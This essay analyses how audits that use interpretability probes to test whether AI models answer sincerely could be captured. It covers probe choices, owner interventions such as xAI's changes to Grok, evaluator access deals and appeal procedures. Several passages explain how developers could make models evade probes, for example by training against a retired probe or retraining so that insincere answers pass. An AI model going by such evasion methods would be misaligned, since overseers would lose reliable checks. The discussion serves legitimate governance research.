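Capture is control of a supposedly neutral process by a party with a stake in its results. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known statement of the idea, argues that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of the economist's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new trunk airline since 1938. Companies can win favourable rules because each of them gains a lot, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to organise against the rules. A developer accused of making its model insincere would have a similar advantage, because few of its users would follow an argument about how a probe's training data was labelled or which layer of the model it reads.

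Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They argue that scholars often diagnose capture just because an industry gained from a rule, even though a rule can benefit both the industry and the public. They count regulation as captured only if it repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry intentionally causes the shift.

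Lopsided readings alone do not meet this test, since probes can lean to one side for several innocent reasons. A critic would need something like an email asking for labels that favour one party, and readings that moved after the labels changed. The test is easier to apply to the sincerity question, where the public interest is in an accurate report of whether the model says what it registers as true. It is harder to apply to the accuracy question, because people who disagree about the right answer will also disagree about whether the readings moved away from it.

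Requiring intent can also miss real problems. In the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook through common backgrounds and social ties. AI evaluators and developers recruit from the same small field, so evaluators could come to share developers' outlook without leaving any written evidence of intent.

### Seven points of influence

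The developer controls the training text, although anyone who publishes a lot can affect it, as state media appear to have done in China. A probe is poor at detecting this kind of influence, so evidence of it would have to come from the developer's records of which documents it added, removed or rewrote. Training a model on an honesty signal can also make that signal less informative.

Whoever builds the probe controls the labels, and often has another company's model do part of the labeling, as Kozlowski and colleagues did in the persona study. They also screened out controversial subjects. A builder with a political stake could misuse such a screen by marking a disputed subject as uncontroversial, which would put one side's answer into the training set as fact. If the builder publishes the labels, critics can find these entries, change them and refit the probe.

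The builder also chooses the type of probe and the layer and token at which it reads the activations. For two of their three probes, Kozlowski and colleagues used the layer where the probe was most accurate on ordinary statements. This is a good rule because the contested claims play no part in the choice. The third probe had to use the layer for which a ready-made sparse autoencoder existed. If a builder picked a layer after seeing the probe's readings on contested claims, the only evidence might be a log of discarded runs.

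The auditor controls the persona during a test, and the developer or its business customer controls it in ordinary use, because they write the model's instructions. In the persona study, a single sentence of instruction moved many readings across the midpoint. Even instructions that sound neutral can have an effect. With no instruction, common words that Llama 3.1 8B associated with "liberal" were no more likely than others to be associated with "good" (a correlation of 0.02). When the model was told to respond as a helpful AI assistant, a weak link appeared (0.21). Although this result concerns single words rather than truth readings, it is a reason for auditors to publish the full text of their instructions.

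The probe's user sets the threshold, and outsiders can easily check that choice if the user publishes the raw readings. The typical liberal claim in the persona study, for example, scores 0.86 on one probe and 0.68 on another, so it passes on both at a threshold of 0.6, on one at 0.8 and on neither at 0.9. If the user reports only "passed" or "failed", outsiders can't make this comparison.

The client who pays for an audit often chooses which claims to test. A ministry could submit 50 statements on which it is plainly right and leave out the disputed ones. A critic could expose this by drawing a random sample from the ministry's press releases and comparing it with the list.

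Whoever owns the results decides what to publish. Suppressing results leaves the least evidence of capture, since outsiders may not know the test took place.

### Picking one probe out of twenty

Suppose an invented transport ministry says that its new speed limits reduced road deaths, and the evidence is mixed. An auditor builds 20 probes by combining five layers, two sets of training statements and two points at which to read the activations. Each probe classifies at least 96 percent of ordinary facts correctly. They give the ministry's claim these readings:

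| Layer | Trained on cities, read at end of statement | Trained on cities, read at end of prompt | Trained on films, read at end of statement | Trained on films, read at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 24 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 28 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The ministry could publish the 0.84 and the opposition the 0.16, and each would be quoting a genuine reading from an accurate probe. In the full table, every reading at the end of the prompt is above 0.5 and every reading at the end of the statement is below it, so the probes do not settle whether the model represents the claim as true.

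In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect to measure how much harm this kind of freedom can do. A fixed analysis would wrongly find an effect 5 percent of the time. The figure rose to 61 percent when the simulated researcher could choose between outcome measures, add participants, drop a condition or adjust for gender.

Advance registration removes much of this freedom. Before scoring the contested claims, the auditor deposits a dated plan with an outside body. The plan fixes the labels, probe, layer, reading point, persona, threshold and wording of the claims, so only one of the 20 readings can be the main result. There is some evidence from medicine that this works. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government and found that 17 of the 30 published before 2000 reported a significant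 benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome, only 2 of 25 did. The drop is very large, though other research practices may also have changed.

An auditor could still run all 20 probes in private and then register the most convenient one, and with an open model nobody would know. To prevent this, the other side could supply the claims after registration, or the auditor could sample them from statements officials make later. Someone must also compare the final report with the registered plan. When a team led by Ben Goldacre checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. The auditor should also publish the readings from the other 19 probes, because the registered probe can still be a poor choice.

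### Owners: Elon Musk and Grok

A model's owner can bypass the probe by changing the model itself. In June 2025, a user asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadlier. Musk called this "objectively false", said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. Most counts of politically motivated killings at the time also showed more deaths from right-wing violence, although the totals depend on how researchers classify each attacker.

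Later that month, Musk proposed using a new version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", correcting errors and filling gaps, and then retraining on the result. In early July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the instruction within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed those messages on a separate set of instructions. Outsiders could date the change because xAI had started publishing Grok's instructions in May, after an earlier incident.

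The *New York Times* asked successive versions of Grok political questions. It found that by July 11, answers had moved right on more than half the questions and left on about a third.

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence of intent is unusually good because Musk announced his aim in public. The evidence of a shift is mixed, and the public record does not show which change, if any, affected Grok's answer on political violence. An owner is also free to give a product a political outlook, so the complaint against xAI rests mainly on the company's marketing of Grok as truth-seeking.

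An auditor could use a probe to check for one of Musk's two methods, giving the model new instructions, by comparing readings with and without them, as in the America.gov case. A probe could not help with his other method, retraining on rewritten text, because retraining could change the answer and the reading together, and the new model would then pass a test of sincerity. Outsiders cannot tell how far xAI carried out the retraining plan without seeing its training text.

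### Governments: visas for people who check facts

A government can influence a probe's labels by making it risky to work on them. In a cable reported by Reuters in early December 2025, the State Department told consular officers to look for past work in fields such as fact-checking, content moderation and online safety among applicants for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to seek to refuse anyone they found responsible for, or complicit in, censoring protected speech in the United States.

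The administration said it was defending free speech and did not want foreigners coming to the country to work as censors of Americans. It also pointed out that social media companies had locked President Trump's own accounts. On December 23, it barred five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of "organized efforts to coerce American platforms" into suppressing views they opposed. A federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining Ahmed, who lives in the United States as a permanent resident.

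The concern about coercion has some basis, since a Facebook employee cited government pressure as a reason for removing posts about a man-made virus. But the cable covered both removing posts and publishing fact-checks, and publishing a fact-check does not remove anyone's post. The administration also has a stake, because fact-checkers often rate its statements.

A developer that wanted careful labels for claims about elections or vaccines might well recruit former fact-checkers. Some of them could now decline because their visas, or those of relatives, might be at risk. The remaining candidates would then do the labeling, and although the visa policy is public, there would be no record of the people who never applied. If the FTC adopted its proposal on hidden steering, an American developer might also change its labels to avoid an investigation.

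### Evaluators work on the developer's terms

Anyone can probe an open model such as Llama or Qwen3, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers set during training. Users of a closed model see only its output, so an outside auditor needs the developer's permission to read the activations. Two developers recently let evaluators work inside their offices. Neither arrangement concerns political claims, but a probe auditor might face similar terms.

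Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has given "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes reported the main terms in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and the evaluators Apollo Research and Transluce. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

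| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on any further requests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require redactions in set categories, and it decides what falls within them | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
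| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on the missing material | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected the conclusions |

These terms have already had a large effect. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report but accepted that this "makes it hard for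 others to verify METR's work".

OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could see the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo Research was saying by December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and outside researchers warned that the pilot might not reach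 a definite finding.

OpenAI also influenced what the assessors would test. In September, it published four priority areas and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The assessors still have some freedom. METR, for instance, sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected.

Goodfire's work is the closest to a probe audit because it analyses model internals. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

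Redactions could remove the details that the other side needs to dispute a probe's result. Suppose an auditor reports that a closed model's statements about a ministry's figures contradict the model's internal representation. The ministry would want the labels, layer, threshold and error rates, but the developer could treat several of these as confidential for ordinary commercial reasons. A contract could list in advance which details the auditor may always publish. Alternatively, an outsider could read the full text and judge the redactions, as METR (2026) did with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, though the public would then have to trust that outsider.

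### Who hires the auditors?

AI companies could capture the process by choosing their own auditors. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, and it chose the four assessors itself.

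In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

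Some AI evaluators already avoid direct payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no fee for its OpenAI pilot. Anthropic's criteria also rule out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially. These rules deal with money, but an evaluator still needs the developer's permission to return next year. Resident bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares METR, work for a regulator with a legal right of entry.

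Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on developers, but it would also give officials power over them, which would be a serious problem if an audit concerned a claim by the same government.

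## How could someone appeal against a probe-based finding?

Someone could appeal against a probe-based finding on four grounds: the probe was faulty, the question was not factual, the evidence has changed, or the consequence was disproportionate. No body yet exists to hear such appeals. The closest equivalents are Meta's Oversight Board and the bodies that settle disputes between social media platforms and their users in the European Union. Both mainly judge posts against a platform's rules and leave disputed facts to others.

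### Grounds and standing

Someone could appeal on the ground that the probe reading was faulty, for example because the probe's builder mislabelled some training statements or the auditor left out part of the conversation. This kind of appeal concerns whether the AI was sincere, so reviewers can decide it without settling the disputed claim.

An appellant can object to the sentence the auditor scored by arguing that the question was not one of fact. For instance, "Immigration raises crime" does not specify which measure to use, so a low probe reading for it is weak evidence that a model was insincere in saying it.

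New evidence about the world matters less to a sincerity finding than to an accuracy finding. Suppose an answer from March is labelled as not matching what the model registered as true at the time. If an agency revises the relevant statistic in June, the label is still correct, but it may mislead readers who think it is about the statistic.

Someone can accept the finding and appeal only its consequence, such as an order to retrain a model because of one probe reading.

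Standing is the right to bring an appeal. One way to allot it would be:

| Ground | Developer | User | Person or party the claim concerns | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty probe | Yes | Yes, for an answer the user received | Yes, if readers would take the finding as a comment on them | Yes, if the finding contradicts its own statement |
| Not a question of fact | Yes | Yes, for an answer the user received | Yes | Yes, if the finding contradicts its own statement |
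| Changed evidence | Yes, including a new version of the model | Yes, with a dated source | Yes, with a dated source | Yes, with data that outsiders can check |
| Disproportionate consequence | Yes, if it must pay or retrain | Yes, if the user loses a service | Yes, if the label harms them | Only if it bears the consequence, not if it imposed it |

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, also lets people appeal when they report a post and the platform leaves it up. A similar right would let a campaign group appeal when an auditor declined to label an answer, but it would also bring in many more cases. Requests to remove posts made up 39 percent of eligible disputes in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), and three civil society groups accounted for more than 1,000 of the disputes the centre reviewed. A political party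 could likewise organise large numbers of appeals against answers it dislikes. Article 21 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, partly addresses this problem by letting a platform refuse to take part if the same dispute has already been resolved on the same grounds.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts. It must respond to the Board's wider recommendations within 60 days, but it may reject them. Under a similar system for probe-based labels, hearing a few prominent cases could improve the rules for everyone, but most people with a wrong label would never get a hearing.

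The Oversight Board can often decide a case without settling a disputed fact. In a 2026 ruling listed in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, it found that Meta should remove a deepfake video of a British local politician talking about immigration. It ruled that the video contained hate speech against refugees, which is a judgment about Meta's rules.

The Oversight Board dealt more directly with disputed facts after Meta asked it in July 2022 whether to keep removing about 80 claims about COVID-19. About nine months later, the Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* advised Meta to continue while the World Health Organization's emergency declaration lasted, but to start reassessing each claim. Tech Policy Press noted that this opinion was not binding.

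Meta had left it to public health authorities to decide whether the claims were false. The Board did not decide this for itself, but it saw samples of Meta's correspondence with the authorities. In one exchange, Meta asked whether COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority replied that there was no evidence of this, but mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination. The reply would therefore support a rule against claiming that the vaccines cause heart attacks, but not one against claiming that they cause heart problems in general.

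Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million posts as COVID-19 misinformation and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal, or about 5 percent. The true share of mistakes could be higher, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity.

### Dispute bodies in the European Union

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take a platform's decision to an independent body, free or for a nominal fee. They don't have to use the platform's own complaint system first, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. National regulators certify the bodies for up to five years. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine. Ireland has since certified another, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified*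 (2026). Platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions.

Platforms handle most appeals internally. The European Commission reports that users have contested 165 million decisions through internal systems and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes these bodies as the first with standing to review such decisions independently of a platform's own measurements.

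Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish company, started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. In the year to March 2026, it made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. It saw the disputed content in only 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent of those. In the other 7,378, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Most of these default rulings concerned suspended accounts, and nobody outside the platform learned whether the suspensions were justified.

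User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1 percent of those where it could review the substance. These rates cover only disputes that users chose to pursue, so they don't show how often platforms are wrong in general. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports the figures and was partly written by User Rights staff. It also reports that the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in about 90 percent of TikTok cases but only about 13 percent of Meta cases.

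Appeals Centre Europe reviews whether a platform followed its own policies, with some reference to human rights. The regulator Coimisiún na Meán (2024) certified it as an expert in platforms' terms and conditions, not in epidemiology or crime statistics. The Centre overturned 70 percent of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, but only 96 of 310 decisions (31 percent) to leave up alleged misinformation. It upheld all 12 removals for misinformation that it reviewed.

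One misinformation dispute concerned a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to give a newsreader a fake voiceover about Russia launching missiles at Ukraine. The centre could tell from the editing that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, so it did not need to investigate any missile launch. TikTok had not removed the video by mid-April.

### One appeal from start to finish

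In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot what police figures show about violent crime last year. The chatbot replies, "Violent crime fell by 4 percent." This is the national police agency's figure, but a large survey of victims suggests a rise. An independent auditor's probe gives the reply a reading of 0.12. The auditor flags readings below 0.2, so it labels the reply "model registers otherwise". The developer appeals, arguing that the probe is faulty. The police agency also appeals, because newspapers have reported the label as proof that its figure is wrong.

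On the first day, the appeal panel marks the label "under appeal" and adds a line explaining that the label is not a judgment on whether violent crime fell. This addresses part of the agency's complaint before anyone re-runs the probe.

The auditor then gives both parties its record of the decision, which contains the text the auditor scored, the probe's reading, the threshold, the model version, the training labels and the readings from every other probe the auditor tried. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that such a record should let a reader explain a decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. Without one, people read labels too broadly, for instance by taking "accepted" to mean "true".

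Brandes also describes a rule from American administrative law, under which an agency defending a decision in court may elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones. The panel applies the same rule to the auditor. The auditor may explain its probe but may not defend the label with a better one it built after the appeal began.

A complete record can still be false, so a laboratory has to repeat the measurement. The panel chooses the laboratory and pays it from a common fund. The developer must give the laboratory access to the stored version of the model. If it refuses, the panel will assume that the missing evidence would have counted against the developer. The panel does not follow Appeals Centre Europe's default rule, which favours the complainant, because here the complainant is the developer, who holds the evidence and could win by withholding it.

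The laboratory gets the same reading of 0.12, then discovers that the auditor had scored the reply without the user's question. The reading is 0.78 when the question is included. The statement "Police recorded 4 percent less violent crime last year" scores 0.81, while "People suffered less violent crime last year" scores 0.15. The model seems to distinguish between the crime police record and the crime people suffer, and its reply was a sincere answer to a question about police figures.

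The laboratory also tests the probe on 300 answers about crime statistics that both parties accept as honest. The probe flags 27 of them, a false positive rate of 9 percent. The auditor had reported a rate of 1 percent based on ordinary chat, so its other labels on crime statistics are less reliable than it had claimed.

The panel hears from the police agency and the survey's director about how each counts offences. It uses their evidence to work out what the question and the reply meant. It does not decide which measure of violence is better, so it does not give the agency a ruling that crime fell.

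On day 60, the panel withdraws the label. The auditor publishes a correction where the label appeared, explains that it left out the user's question, and notifies users who saw the label. It keeps the original record in a public archive, marked as withdrawn, and rechecks other labels it produced the same way. Sixty days is slightly shorter than Appeals Centre Europe's average, but during an election campaign the notice added on the first day would probably matter more than the ruling.

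If the reading had stayed low when the question was included, and the model had contradicted its reply when asked neutrally, the panel could have replaced the label with a narrower one: "In tests on March 3, this answer did not match the model's neutral answers."

### How much should the auditor disclose?

To check a reading fully, a party needs the probe's weights, but a developer could use those weights to train its next model to pass the test. The police agency cannot train the model, so the main risk in giving it the weights is that they might leak. The developer may have commercial reasons to withhold the model's activations from the agency.

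In the invented case, only the laboratory could see the probe's weights, the model's activations and a set of unused test claims. The parties could see everything else. The agency would have to trust the laboratory's calculations, though it could rely on them less by appointing its own expert to examine the withheld material under a duty of confidentiality.

The auditor can also limit how long it keeps the weights secret, for example by retiring each probe after six months, publishing its weights and test claims, and switching to a new one. Critics could then recheck every label from the old probe. Training a model against the old probe might still help a developer evade the new one, because probes built from similar statements may rely on much the same direction in the activations. The auditor could test this by training a model against the retired probe and checking whether the new probe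 still detects the model's insincere answers.

Much of the information an appellant needs, such as how to challenge a label, would not help a developer evade a probe, but existing records often leave it out. Brandes assessed the format of the EU's public database of moderation decisions against ten questions that a decision record should answer. The format covers four in full and two in part, but omits why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it and how to challenge it. In a sample of 25 real entries, only two addressed any of these four points in their free text. The sample is small, and a language model coded the entries before Brandes checked the coding.

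### Expiry dates and automatic review

The Oversight Board wanted Meta to set a public schedule, such as every three or six months, for reviewing the COVID-19 claims it removed, and to let outsiders challenge individual claims. About two weeks after the Board's opinion, the World Health Organization ended the COVID-19 emergency, which had been the basis for Meta's global rule. Meta therefore declined to review the claims one by one, according to its June 2023 update to *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* (2022).

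Meta also refused to have a different fact-checker review appeals against a fact-checker's rating. It argued that fact-checkers are scarce and should spend their time on posts that are spreading quickly. But it agreed to explain that "false" means false on the best evidence available when Meta last reviewed the policy.

Probe-based labels need the same qualification, with a date. A label on a monthly jobs figure could expire when the agency is due to revise that figure, while one on a historical event could last for years. Re-running the same probe on the same stored model and text gives the same reading each time, so it can't show that a label is out of date. An automatic review has to check for changes such as a new version of the model, a revised statistic or a correction to the probe's training labels.

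Renewing labels need not take many people. An auditor with 5,000 active labels that each expired after 90 days would handle about 20,000 renewals a year. Software could check each one for changes, and if it found changes in 3 percent, people would need to review about 600. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content in almost five times as many cases last year.

When an agency changes its position, the auditor should review the label but not cancel it automatically. Otherwise, an agency could get rid of an inconvenient label just by rewriting a web page, as the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism.

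An appeal should also be able to continue after a label expires. Because Meta ended its global rule without reviewing the 80 claims, users whose posts it had removed never learned whether Meta still considered those claims false. A developer that had paid a fine over a probe reading would still need a ruling on whether the finding was justified when the auditor made it.

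## Who should decide when a probe and officials disagree?

Independent evaluators are best placed to decide whether a model's answer is sincere, provided that neither the developer nor the officials in the dispute choose or pay them. The truth of the disputed claim should stay open to argument, because every institution that could rule on it either lacks the knowledge or has a stake in the outcome. The main weakness of this division is that many people will mistake a finding about the model's sincerity for a finding about whether the claim is true.

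### The candidates

An adjudicator is a person or body whose decision people treat as settling a dispute. The table compares six possible adjudicators with the option of having none.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Accountability | Speed | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High on the model, mixed on the facts | Low, since its own product is in question | To owners and customers | Days | Easy, but often out of public view |
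| Government agency | High in its own field, usually low on probes | Low if its own statement is in dispute | To elected officials and courts | Weeks or months | Hard, since officials must admit an error |
| Courts | Depends on expert witnesses | High if judges are secure in their posts | Written reasons and appeals | Often years | Slow, through appeals |
| Standing expert panel | High if members have a record on similar tasks | Depends on who appoints them | Weak unless it publishes reasons | Weeks or months | Fairly easy |
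| Independent evaluators | High on sincerity, limited on accuracy | Moderate, since they need the developer's permission | Mostly through reputation | Weeks | Easy, by repeating the test |
| Politically mixed citizens | Good on plain claims, low on probes | High as a group | Weak, but anyone can inspect the procedure | Hours for a crowd, weeks for a panel | Easy, by asking again |
| No adjudicator | Depends on the reader | High, though someone chooses what to publish | None for the outcome | Immediate | Continuous, but old claims keep circulating |

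Developers already assess their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets out how the company defines and measures it. Harvey's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic tested six models, including Claude, GPT-5 and Grok, and released the data so that competitors could check the results. Outsiders can repeat such tests because the tests use the models' answers, but a probe test requires access to a model's internal activations, which outsiders don't have when the model is closed.

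An agency may know its subject better than anyone, but if it settled its own disagreements with a probe, it would be judging its own claims. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the order on models that agencies buy, requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This rule is sensible, but it gives officials a say in which information is reliable. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argues that the order would in practice make companies conform to the administration's ideology. The order's wording alone doesn't prove this, but the agencies applying it answer to a president whose own claims are sometimes in dispute.

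Unlike the other options, courts can rule that a party has not proved its case without declaring the opposite true. But they hear only the disputes that someone brings, and a ruling on a claim about an election would probably come long after the vote.

*Psychological Elitism* (2026) argues that people owe experts deference only if the experts have shown that they perform better at the task in question. An economist's record on unemployment would not qualify that economist to interpret a probe. The paper also criticises psychologists who explain people's behaviour by unconscious influences, on the grounds that such explanations are only as convincing as the reasons for thinking that the experts' indirect inferences are more accurate than people's own accounts. Probe evaluators likewise need reasons for thinking that a probe is more accurate than the model's own account, and with the larger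 Qwen3 model, asking it about its answers worked better than the probe.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, proposes a rule called maximum equal approval for politically mixed groups. Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer represents their view fairly, then choose the answer whose lowest approval from any side is highest. If answer A gets 85 percent approval from one side and 40 percent from the other, and answer B gets 62 and 60 percent, the rule selects B. This works well for disputes about values, but on a factual question it could favour an answer that leaves out a well-established fact because one side dislikes it.

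Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors had users compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Harrison (2025), both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on the same research, argues that ordinary Americans should have a voice in deciding when models should be neutral and when they should take a stance. Agreement between the parties makes the perception more credible, but it does not show that the answers were inaccurate.

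Publishing the disagreement without a ruling would leave the judgment to readers. An article in Ripon Forum, a Republican policy magazine, favours public rankings of AI models over official control. It cites a free-speech ranking of American colleges in which the top score rose from 64 percent in 2020 to nearly 80 percent in 2026. Competition may well have helped, but whoever writes a ranking's scoring rule has some of an adjudicator's power.

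Independent evaluators can be wrong too. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, calls for independent platforms to monitor political bias, but warns that the questionnaires used in many bias studies have biases of their own.

No adjudicator will be completely neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that neutrality is subjective and that training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. They think developers can still approximate neutrality, so the realistic aim is a process whose biases people can see and correct.

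### A body that rules on truthfulness

*Truthful AI*, by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes two kinds of institution: certifiers to test whole systems before release, and adjudicators to rule on individual statements that someone has challenged.

The adjudicators would look for negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The procedure would work roughly like this:

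1. List the meanings that listeners might take from the statement, and weight each by how likely they are to take it that way.
2. Have evaluators with all the known evidence, including later evidence, score the accuracy of each meaning from 0 to 1. Multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.
3. Have a set of benchmark AI systems score the statement as well.
4. Call the statement negligent only if both scores fall below a set threshold.

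The benchmark keeps the adjudicator from blaming a developer for an error that no AI system could have caught at the time. The weights account for listeners understanding the same statement differently. In the invented town where total offences rose but offences per resident fell, suppose 70 percent of listeners take "immigration raised crime" to refer to the total, and evaluators score that meaning 0.95. The other 30 percent take it to refer to the rate, which scores 0.05. The weighted score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, so the statement would pass at a threshold of, say, 0.3. Critics can see and dispute each weight and score separately, which they can't do with a probe's reading.

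When evaluators cannot settle a question, the paper suggests penalising only overconfidence. An AI system could say that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places and that many people disagree, but it could not state flatly that a high minimum wage has no effect on jobs. It could even suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

This rule limits the adjudicator's power but doesn't remove it, because someone must decide which facts are settled enough to state without a caveat. A body that adopted the CDC's new reasoning could demand a caveat on the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. The standard could also discourage correct claims that officials don't yet accept. The paper observes that a carmaker stating fuel consumption could meet the standard more easily than a health agency that wanted an AI system to tell people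 in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne.

*Truthful AI* treats political misuse as a serious danger. In one scenario, political actors appoint sympathetic judges, and later rulings rely on their flawed decisions as precedent. Certifiers could also abuse their position by requiring "brainwashed" systems. The paper recommends that adjudicators publish detailed reasons, treat many rulings as provisional and rely more on outside evidence than on precedent. It would regard any ban on an opinion, even a well-caveated one, as a warning sign.

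It also suggests having several evaluation bodies, but acknowledges that this gives interested parties more targets. If each of five bodies had an independent 10 percent chance of being captured, the chance of all five being captured would be 1 in 100,000, but the chance of at least one being captured would be about 41 percent. People would then need to know which body to distrust. Decentralised systems such as Wikipedia or prediction markets might be harder to capture because they depend on many scattered people.

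### Separating political lean from truth-seeking

The White House order asks for models that are both neutral and truth-seeking. David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting research, note that it does not specify how to measure either quality or what to do when they conflict. Their project page on the research funding site Manifund, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, proposes two separate measures.

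Viewpoint preference (VP) is a model's tendency to describe some people, institutions or positions more favourably than others, whether or not the facts justify it. Epistemic integrity (EI) covers how fairly the model tests hypotheses, weighs evidence and represents other perspectives, and how well it recalls facts and makes forecasts. The two combine into a score for ideological bias:

IB = VP × (1 − EI)

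Suppose model A has a VP of 0.6 and an EI of 0.9. Its bias score is 0.06, because most of its lean presumably reflects the evidence. Model B has the same VP but an EI of 0.5, so its score is 0.30. Model C, with a VP of 0.1 and an EI of 0.4, also scores 0.06, although it handles evidence much worse than model A. A buyer should therefore look at both measures, not just the combined score.

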